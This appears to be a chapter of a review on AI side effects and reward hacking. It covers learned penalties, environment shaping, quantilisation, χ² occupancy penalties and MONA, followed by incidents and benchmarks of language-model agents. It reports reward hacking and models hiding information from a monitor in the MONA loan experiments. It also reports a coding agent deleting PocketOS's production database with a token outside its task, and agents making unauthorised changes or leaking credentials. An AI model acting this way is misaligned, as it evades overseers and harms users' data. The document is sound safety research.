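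The method requires no input from the user, but it depends heavily on what the robot assumes about the past. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that it also requires knowledge of how the environment works. A robot that believes vases are unbreakable learns nothing from an intact one. If the vase arrived this morning, a robot that assumes three crossings will be too confident. A vase in a corner that nobody passes would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it, so the robot has little reason to protect it, even if it is the owner's favourite. The room also reflects the wishes of whoever arranged it, who may not be the person the robot now works for.

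### A learned penalty and a permitted loss

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, use people's feedback to train the agent to predict a penalty for side effects. They keep this penalty separate from the task reward and rank it second. The agent first works out how well it could do the task, then minimises the penalty without giving up more than a fixed amount of task performance, called the slack.

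Their main example is a robot that has to push a box across a room as fast as possible and dirties a rug on the way. With invented numbers, it might have three routes:

| Route | Steps | Rug squares dirtied | Penalty at 10 per square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Over one corner | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| All the way round | 14 | 0 | 0 |

With no slack, the robot goes straight across. With a slack of 2 steps it crosses the corner, and with a slack of 4 it goes all the way round. More slack changes nothing, because the robot takes the faster of two equally clean routes.

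A penalty weight could produce the same three choices. If the robot minimised steps plus λ times the penalty, it would go straight across for λ below 0.1, over the corner for λ between 0.1 and 0.2, and all the way round for λ above 0.2. But the designer would have to decide how many steps a dirty square is worth, whereas with slack the designer only has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also give a way to calculate the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. Their program finds the best plan, disables every action that causes a side effect, and plans again. The slack is the difference between the two results, which is 14 − 10 = 4 steps here. If no plan remains, the side effect is unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack. The method does not weigh a further reduction in side effects against the extra slack it requires. If a 25% loss in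 task performance leaves a penalty of 3 and a 50% loss removes it, an agent allowed the 50% loss will accept it to remove those 3 points.

The paper's formula for applying the slack limits the agent's loss at each step to (1 − γ) times the total slack. With a slack of 4 and the paper's γ of 0.95, the limit is 0.2. In the example, the first step sideways already brings a loss of more than 1, so the formula would keep the robot on the rug. The paper's agents did learn to avoid side effects, so the program presumably applied the slack less strictly.

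### How much feedback the agent needs

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated worlds, each a 15 × 15 grid. In one, the agent pushes a box over surfaces that it can damage mildly (a penalty of 5) or severely (10). In the other, a car can splash water by driving fast through puddles, which is worse if there are pedestrians nearby. For each kind of feedback, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the penalty for situations the feedback had not covered.

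| Feedback | What the person does | Result where side effects were avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | states the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | large reduction with 500 queries |
| Strict approval | rejects any randomly chosen action that has a side effect | large reduction with 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | rejects only severe side effects | weaker, because the agent never learns about mild ones |
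| Corrections | watches the agent work and replaces bad actions | needed few samples |
| Demonstrations | performs the task a limited number of times | better than no feedback, but not reliable even with more of it |

A program gave all the feedback, and some of the comparisons used up to 7,000 queries. At five seconds per answer, a person would need nearly ten hours to answer 7,000 queries and about 40 minutes to answer 500. Corrections need fewer samples, but somebody has to watch the agent the whole time.

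The agent can also learn by trying actions in a simulator. This worked after a reasonable number of runs, but somebody must first put the penalties into the simulator. That brings back the risk of misspecification the method was supposed to reduce.

They also compared their method with a version of Krakovna and colleagues' weighted penalty, adapted to use side effects learned from random queries. The adapted penalty did poorly however many queries it had, but with a perfect model of the side effects it was sometimes nearly as good as the best possible agent. This comparison is weak evidence about relative reachability, because the adaptation replaced that deviation measure with the learned one.

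Where the agent could not avoid side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack at 15% of the task's expected cost, and strict approval did worse than most other kinds of feedback. When a person rejects every available action, the feedback doesn't show which one does the least damage, so the method fails where the size of the penalty matters most.

### Biased feedback and missing features

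Several of these kinds of feedback bias what the agent learns. When a person corrects an action, the agent assumes every other action in that state is unacceptable. When it compares its own plan with a demonstration, it treats every difference as a side effect. If the person happens to go left around a table, the agent learns that going right is harmful, although both may be fine. Corrections and demonstrations also cover only the states the agent or the person visits, so the agent learns little about the rest. Random queries don't have this bias, but people may find it hard to judge an isolated action or rate its harm exactly.

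A missing feature does more damage. When Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated the experiments without the features that the agent's task did not need, feedback helped much less. The box-pushing agent knew whether it was pushing a box but not what was under it, and the car knew its speed but not whether there was a puddle or a pedestrian. Suppose a quarter of the pushes are over a rug, with a penalty of 10, and the rest are over bare floor, with no penalty. The agent cannot tell them apart, so the best it can do is predict a penalty of 2.5 for every push. It then has a small reason not to go round the rug, because the detour involves more pushes.

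More feedback can't fix this, because the agent can't represent what the feedback is about. The other methods in this section have the same limit, since an agent can't ask about a rug that is not in its model, or infer anything from the rug being clean. The 2021 survey mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and carried on cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. A user can't teach a cleaner to avoid faeces and clean up dust if it can't tell them apart.

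The method has two further limits. It assigns a penalty to each action separately, so it can't handle damage that depends on a sequence of actions. It also puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects, and Saisubramanian and colleagues say that this order may have to change when a side effect threatens safety. With a slack of 2 steps, the robot in the example would still dirty one square of the rug. That may be acceptable for a rug, but not if a person is lying on it. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues' rule of never changing a locked feature is the better choice.

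### Changing the room instead of the robot

If the agent can't learn about the rug, the owner could roll it up. Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein call this environment shaping, and proposed it in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021). The agent plans its task without knowing anything about side effects and shows a few sample runs to a designer, who will usually be the user. The designer estimates the damage and chooses the change to the room with the highest value of

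$$U = (\text{penalty before}) - (\text{penalty after}) - (\text{cost of the change})$$

The agent then replans in the changed room. If it can no longer do its task well enough, the designer undoes the change and tries another. The process ends when the damage is small enough or no remaining change is worth making.

In the 2022 experiments, dirtying the rug has a penalty of 5. The designer can avoid it by removing the rug, which subtracts 0.4 per unit of area, or by covering it with a protective sheet, which subtracts 0.2. For a rug of 9 units, removal has a value of 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 and the sheet has a value of 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, so the designer covers the rug. The agent's plan doesn't depend on the rug, so the sheet leaves its route unchanged. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that this holds for any change that affects only features the plan doesn't depend on.

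In a test of shaping on the box-pushing task, the designer had 24 possible changes to choose from, including moving a vase into a corner and blocking access to the rug. After seeing at most five runs, the designer found a change that removed the side effects without slowing the agent down. Choosing from only three varied changes worked about as well and halved the number of changes the designer had to evaluate. An agent that learned from 500 pieces of feedback did not reduce the side effects, but it was at a disadvantage because it had no slack and its model did not include the features it needed.

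In a driving task with potholes, where the agent had a slack of 25%, shaping removed all side effects after ten sample runs if the designer evaluated every possible change. If the designer evaluated only four changes, shaping reduced the side effects but didn't remove them all. Some of the changes lowered the speed limit, which is more a restriction on the car than a change to the road.

Shaping needs a user who can predict what the agent will do, may rearrange its surroundings and has a list of possible changes. It also moves some of the work from the robot's designer to its owner. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that participants in their studies were generally willing to make minor changes to avoid side effects. This is evidence about people's attitudes, since a program chose the changes in the shaping experiments. They also mention that Amazon covered skylights and moved air-conditioning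 units for its warehouse robots, but those changes made the robots better at their task and were not meant to prevent side effects.

A permanent change can cause trouble later, since a vase in the corner may get in the way of the robot's next task or of another robot. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that one agent repeats one task, and say that extending the method to several tasks is not straightforward. The 2021 survey adds that shaping does not suit agents whose models change often, because the user would have to start again after each update.

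The survey also says that research on side effects relies on toy domains. The survey team started a public collection of real incidents so that researchers could see which of their assumptions hold in practice. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that real people respond slowly and make mistakes, but they leave the problem of making their methods robust to such errors for later work.

Querying about features, learning a penalty from feedback and environment shaping have been tested in gridworlds, and inferring preferences from the initial state has been tested in small proof-of-concept environments. This puts all four at the third grade on the scale of evidence.

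## Limiting how hard the reward is optimised

The remedies described so far are meant to supply what the reward leaves out, either by measuring change or by asking people. Another group leaves the reward as it is and limits how hard the agent pursues it. Most ordinary ways of doing a task are fairly safe, and the worst damage tends to come from unusual behaviour that scores very well. These remedies therefore also help against reward hacking, which an impact penalty can make worse. The cleaning robot that shuts its eyes, for example, hacks its reward by behaving unlike any normal cleaner.

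### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market. An agent that only maximises its winnings has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how often human traders take it. It ranks the actions by its given reward and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction $q$ of the total probability. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities. With $q = 1$ the agent imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ shrinks towards 0 it behaves more like a maximiser.

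Suppose somebody has recorded 10,000 ways of cleaning an office, all equally likely, and one of them is to cover the camera and report no mess. This trick gets the highest score, so a maximiser always chooses it. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ draws at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring ways, so it chooses the trick one time in 1,000.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let $p(a)$ be the trusted probability of action $a$, and let $h(a)$ be its expected harm, which is never negative. The quantiliser gives each action it keeps a probability of at most $p(a)/q$, and gives every other action a probability of 0. Its expected harm is therefore

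$$\sum_a p_q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,h(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,h(a)$$

where $p_q(a)$ is the quantiliser's own probability for the action. The sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution, so quantilising multiplies expected harm by at most $1/q$. If the trusted distribution leads to disaster 1 time in 10,000 and $q$ is 0.1, the quantiliser does so at most 1 time in 1,000. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful, or how to measure harm, for the bound to hold.

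Taylor also proved that quantilising collects the most reward possible if no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. As *When to Use Quantilization* explains, collecting the most reward under this limit means raising the best-scoring actions to the limit and dropping the rest.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot receives falsely high rewards in the shower, so a maximiser would find the shower and stay there. The quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there.

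If $k$ of $n$ states are corrupt and rewards run from 0 to 1, the paper sets the threshold at $1 - \sqrt{k/n}$. With 100 corrupt states out of 10,000, the threshold is 0.9. Suppose 1,000 states have observed rewards at or above it. In the worst case, these include all 100 corrupt states, each with a true reward of 0. An agent that picks among the 1,000 at random then has a 90% chance of choosing a state with a true reward of at least 0.9, so its expected true reward is at least 0.81. The paper proves that the average loss approaches zero as the share of corrupt states shrinks.

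### Where the bound fails

The $1/q$ bound applies to a single draw. If an agent quantilises at every step, the factors multiply, so a particular sequence of $T$ actions can be up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely as under the trusted policy. Suppose a disaster requires four particular actions in a row, and a trusted worker takes each of them 10% of the time. The worker causes the disaster 1 time in 10,000. If each action has the highest score on its step, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ takes all four with certainty. Drawing once from a trusted distribution over whole plans restores the bound, but somebody has to provide that distribution and the agent has to rank complete plans.

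The trusted distribution also has to be safe. If it causes harm 5% of the time, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ may do so half the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, compares the method to picking an apple from a large heap that contains a rotten one. It also raises the questions of where such distributions come from and how a designer should choose the acceptable risk. Lowering $q$ tends to improve performance and raise the risk until the agent fails, possibly without warning. Armstrong and Levinstein had the same worry about lowering λ. The $1/q$ bound gives a quantiliser's designer slightly more guidance, but only if they know how often the trusted distribution leads to disaster.

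Rare events like this are hard to estimate. A designer who has watched 1,000 safe runs can't tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 1 in 10 million.

A quantiliser is also limited to things the trusted distribution already does. If human researchers have a one-in-a-billion chance of writing down a cure for some disease, a quantiliser needs a $q$ of about one billionth to find it reliably, and the bound then allows a billionfold increase in harm. The bound also covers only harms, so a quantiliser can drop useful behaviour that the reward leaves out. For example, many cleaners may water the plants, which takes time and earns no reward. If the fastest tenth never do, a quantiliser that chooses from that tenth will let the plants die.

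*Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilising agent has no special reason to keep the quantilising rule when it improves itself or builds another agent, a problem similar to that of Armstrong's helper. Whether this matters depends on the trusted distribution, since an agent that imitates office cleaners will rarely build anything.

### Defining reward hacking by a trusted policy

Quantilisation sets a fixed limit on how far each action's probability can rise. A designer can instead subtract a penalty that grows with the agent's distance from the trusted policy, so a large enough reward can justify moving further away. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the trusted policy the base policy and uses it to define reward hacking.

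Under one definition, a reward function is a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy gets.

Without the correlation requirement, the definition would treat the true reward with its sign reversed as a proxy, and optimising it as hacking. Without the threshold, it would also treat every mediocre result as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues note that an earlier definition, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, was so strict that every proxy was hackable unless it was a rescaled copy of the true reward.

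One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers. The true reward is negative total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But an agent that optimises average speed learns to block the slip roads, so that cars on the motorway move freely while the cars behind the blockage never get to work. Nobody had noticed that the proxy fails in this case because human drivers hardly ever block slip roads.

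The base policy is a different threshold from the one in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, which counts an agent's performance as detrimental if the outcome is worse than with no agent. An agent can improve on a harmful base policy and still leave people worse off than they would be without the agent.

### Why the penalty compares situations

Chatbot developers already penalise distance from a trusted policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score well on it. To stop the language model from drifting into nonsense that scores well, they subtract from the score the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its distribution over responses and that of the model they started from.

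This penalty compares how the two policies act in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it should compare which situations they get into. They use the occupancy measure, which is the share of its (discounted) time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(P_0 + \gamma P_1 + \gamma^2 P_2 + \dots\right)$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$.

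The two comparisons can give very different results, because small changes in behaviour add up. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the agent chooses insulin doses, and the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. If the agent gives slightly less insulin each time, its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range, where the base policy would have kept it.

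Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of the usual kind on differences in action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their counterexample, an agent can leave a good state for a bad one that the proxy wrongly prefers, and it cannot return. With γ at 0.99, a base policy that leaves the good state with 1% probability per step spends about half its discounted time in each state. A policy that leaves with 2% probability has almost the same action probabilities (the KL divergence in the good state is about 0.004), but it spends two-thirds of its discounted time in the bad state. The proof makes the difference in action probabilities small enough that the designer's penalty, whatever it is, does not prevent the shift to the bad state.

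They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which penalises rare situations more heavily:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{base}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{base}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{base}(s,a)}$$

Suppose an agent spends 10% of its time in some situation. If the base policy spends 1% of its time there, the KL divergence is about 0.14 and the square root of χ², which the penalty uses, is about 0.9. If the base policy spends only a millionth of its time there, the KL divergence rises to about 1.1 and the square root of χ² rises to 100.

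### What the penalty guarantees

Let $\Delta$ be how much more true reward a policy collects than the base policy, as a discounted average per step, and let $\tilde\Delta$ be the same difference for the proxy. Each is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. For any policy that never does anything the base policy never does, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

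The left side is the improvement in true reward, which nobody can measure directly. The right side depends only on the correlation, the distance and the improvement in the proxy.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the remainder has a variance of $1 - r^2$ under the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that when the agent changes which situations it visits, the average of the remainder can shift by at most the remainder's standard deviation under the base policy times the square root of χ².

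Suppose the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.8 and an agent improves the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If the χ² divergence from the base policy is 1, the true reward has improved by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If the agent moved further from the base policy for the same gain, so that χ² is 4, the bound becomes (0.9 − 1.2)/0.8, which is negative, and the true reward may have fallen.

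Turning the right side into a training objective gives the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. Unlike the λ of an impact penalty, this λ comes from a formula, but the formula requires r, the proxy's correlation with a true reward that nobody has written down. A designer may be able to estimate r by having people rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

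The guarantee protects the agent from doing worse than the base policy, but does not ensure that it can do better. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a world where a better policy exists and the bound never rises above zero. The condition on new behaviour is also strict. If the base policy does nothing, like the inaction baseline of an impact penalty, the agent may not do anything either. The method therefore needs a base policy that already does the task to some extent and sometimes tries alternatives.

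### Results in five environments

In a real problem the occupancy measure is too large to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. They use its output to estimate how much more often the agent visits a situation than the base policy does. They then subtract a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward, update the agent with PPO, and repeat.

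They tested the method in the traffic and diabetes simulators and three other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political consequences of its decisions. In the RLHF test, a small reward model is the proxy, and a larger, more robust one stands in for the true reward. The last environment is a gridworld from Leike and colleagues, where a tomato-watering robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.

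The table shows the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on situations (χ²) | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
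| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the base policy every time. Both penalties prevented this, and in diabetes, traffic and the gridworld the penalty on situations recovered most or all of what an agent trained on the true reward could achieve. In traffic, it did only slightly better than the ordinary KL penalty.

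The pandemic simulator is most similar to the side-effect problem, because its proxy reward omits something people care about. There, the penalty on situations closed only about 11% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. Staying close to a mediocre policy prevents disasters but also rules out most improvements.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty weights for each method, and the table shows results for the weight with the best true reward. As with relative reachability, the results therefore show only that a good weight exists. The penalties on situations worked over a wider range of weights than the penalties on actions, but they were not always stable. In traffic, a version that compared only states, using KL, had a median of −1.34 and a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong.

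For chatbots, comparing situations gives the same result as comparing actions. In each training episode, the model gives one response to a prompt, so its actions can't affect which situations it meets. The KL divergence is also the same if each word counts as a separate step, because only one sequence of words leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ for language models that use tools or train on long conversations.

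Farquhar and colleagues, whose method the rest of this section describes, object that distance from a trusted policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. The penalty is the same for a harmless novel action as for an equally rare harmful one. They add that it is hard to judge how strong the penalty should be if nobody can detect the hacking it is meant to prevent. Impact penalties have a similar weakness, as in the example of the chemical plant that counted only the mass of its waste.

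### Training one step at a time

Quantilisation and distance penalties need a trusted policy that can already do the task. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), requires an overseer who can judge whether a single step looks like a good idea.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to do something now because it makes cheating possible later. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, where the high return requires at least two steps. Such plans are hard to catch because each step may look harmless on its own.

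MONA removes the credit for later rewards. At each step $i$, the agent maximises only

$$r_{MONA}(s_i, a_i) = r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still follow long plans, but it learns them only if the overseer sees the value of each step.

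Farquhar and colleagues prove, using a causal diagram, that at any step a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for the current step, for example by making a bad action look good.

### Three ways to cheat

The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back training passed those rewards to earlier actions.

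In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how much they cover. If the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, the model can write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, and then code that always answers "yes". Over ten runs, models given ordinary training learned tricks of this kind. They scored higher than MONA-trained models on their own tests, but lower on hidden, high-quality tests.

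The second environment involves loan applications. The model rewrites each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewrite. A second model, the monitor, checks the rewrite for mentions of nationality. The data is designed so that cash flow predicts the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. Over five runs, MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality. Ordinary training exceeded that score, while the monitor's penalties stayed under 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

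The ordinarily trained model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its rewrites. In one example, a Welsh teacher's income barely covered her expenses, but the model described her as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the model described her as having little money to spare. Changing the nationality on the applications greatly reduced this model's score but made no difference to the MONA model's.

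Training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, but this experiment is weaker evidence of that than it appears. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so mentioning nationality increased the model's reward. The model still hid the information, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment is a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps, the intended plan earns 0.9. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 30 steps, that plan earns 1.7. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. The MONA agent pushed in one box, because its approval came from a policy that did the task as intended,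 and blocking the camera has no value under that policy.

Farquhar and colleagues published the gridworld code, so other researchers can check that result. They could not share all the details of the language model training because some are proprietary.

A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models sometimes tried this, and even hid information in their opening bids, but they always went back to normal bidding. Because the behaviour MONA was meant to prevent never lasted, the researchers left the test out of their main results.

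### Where the approval comes from

MONA fails if the approval depends on the outcome of the agent's action. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the copy's decision. The agent soon learned to influence the copy by encoding the nationality in the tone of its summary, even though it no longer cooperated with its own later step.

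The safest source of approval is an overseer who predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves only steps that would help them do it. This limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues think it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful a step would be if the agent continued, without watching what it does next. A more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market, would allow more ambitious plans but could bring the problem back. Traders might spot the hidden nationality, predict a high score and raise the approval without explaining why.

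The approval doesn't have to be accurate. When random noise was added to it in the gridworld, the agent had to plan more steps ahead to do the task well, and planning further ahead made cheating more likely. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did well without cheating at some planning distance. A designer who did not know about the camera trick would have trouble finding that distance, just as they would have trouble finding a safe λ.

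### The cost in performance

Almost by definition, a MONA agent collects less of the specified reward than an ordinarily trained agent. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder until they saw how the game turned out. A human overseer would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. AlphaGo could safely learn such moves because the rules of Go specify exactly what counts as winning.

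The MONA paper proves two results about how large the loss can be. If the approval equals the true long-run value of each step under the best policy, the MONA agent is optimal. If it equals the value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert on the specified reward. So MONA can outperform the people it learns from, though in this sense by only one step of policy improvement at a time.

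The experiments don't measure the most important drawback, which is losing long plans that the overseer would have welcomed but doesn't understand, like AlphaGo's move. In all three experiments, the extra reward that ordinary training collected came from cheating, so losing it was a benefit.

Farquhar and colleagues concede other limits. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model can look at its tests and write code that only lists the expected answers. A designer can shorten the steps, but a very capable agent may do serious harm even in a short step. MONA also removes only the incentive to cheat over several steps, so a model might still do so for reasons it acquired elsewhere in training, or set up a trick by accident and then exploit it.

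The household robot is a simple case of damage done in one step. Under MONA, the robot spares the vase only if the overseer notices the vase and rates the shortcut lower because of it. If the overseer thinks only about reaching the door, the shortcut still gets the higher approval. MONA therefore depends on the overseer to think of side effects, as the original reward depended on the designer to do so.

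In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, where they thought monitoring and correcting the reward was enough. They recommended it mainly for future systems whose plans people cannot evaluate, and for special cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

Quantilisation is at least at the second grade on the scale of evidence (proved). The χ² penalty on situations and MONA are at the fourth (tested in large environments or benchmarks), although MONA's language-model tests had only two steps each. The KL penalty on action probabilities is at the fifth (in use in deployed systems), because it is standard in training chatbots with human feedback.

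## Side effects of language-model agents and the safeguards against them

Most of the agents described so far had a numerical reward and a small simulated world, whereas a language-model agent has a written request and access to real software. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command or an email, and a surrounding program called the harness carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses its next action. A request leaves things out just as a reward does. For example, someone who asks an agent to fix a bug does not add that it should leave the customer database alone.

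### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Financial Express, in *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, gives Crane's version of the steps:

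1. During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch. It decided on its own to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.
2. To send the command it needed an access token, and it found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.
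3. The agent made one call to Railway's programming interface (API). Nothing asked it to confirm, and the database was gone in nine seconds. The backups went too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy used for testing. It also quoted one of its written rules, which forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Read literally, the rule covered only commands in git, a version-control program, so it did not forbid deleting a volume through Railway's API, as the agent had done.

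The routine task, the credential mismatch, the rules and the agent's explanation all come from Crane's account. Railway confirmed the parts that involved its own systems. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on the company's blog that the agent had found a long-lived token on disk and called an old endpoint that deleted volumes immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but those who used the API did not. Railway had documented this gap. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support forum thread, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

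Railway then changed the API so that every deletion takes effect only after 48 hours, and it also recovered the data. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, while Crane also blamed Railway for the missing confirmation step. Each had a reason to stress the other's mistakes, but their accounts of the deletion agree.

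### How often agents overstep

One incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures it with SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the request authorises. A program extracts every change the agent made and removes the permitted ones:

$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{explicit} \cup A_{implicit})$$

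Here $W(\tau)$ is the set of changes in run $\tau$, $A_{explicit}$ is the set the user authorised, and $A_{implicit}$ is a small set of permitted bookkeeping changes, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. Any other change is "collateral damage". In one task, a user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint about a software timeout. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and also commented on a linked internal ticket. The comment counts as collateral damage because nobody had asked for it, although some managers would have welcomed it.

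Of 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorised change, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. These changes were most common in the 45 ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The models were instructed to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. On the other tasks, they made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs.

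SABENCH also reports that 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal included collateral damage. This figure is less informative than it looks because ambiguous tasks have no goal to check, and the scoring program counts all of them as achieved. They account for 192 of the 252 successful runs with collateral damage. On tasks with a real goal, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

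What a request authorises is partly a matter of opinion. Three people judged 106 of the possible changes and reached a clear majority on only 78. Their majority judgement matched the program's on 72 of those. Armstrong found the same difficulty in defining low impact without human values, although the benchmark's designers could settle it task by task.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one, the user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account. The researchers tested 24 combinations of four models, three harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2%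 of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations. Reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.1% at high effort and 19.3% at low effort). Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures in the task (23.5%) than when the environment contained planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

*SNARE* (2026) reports a similar figure, 19.51%, for coding agents on different tasks. The paper shows four agent–model pairs handling a request to migrate a database, and all four leaked production credentials.

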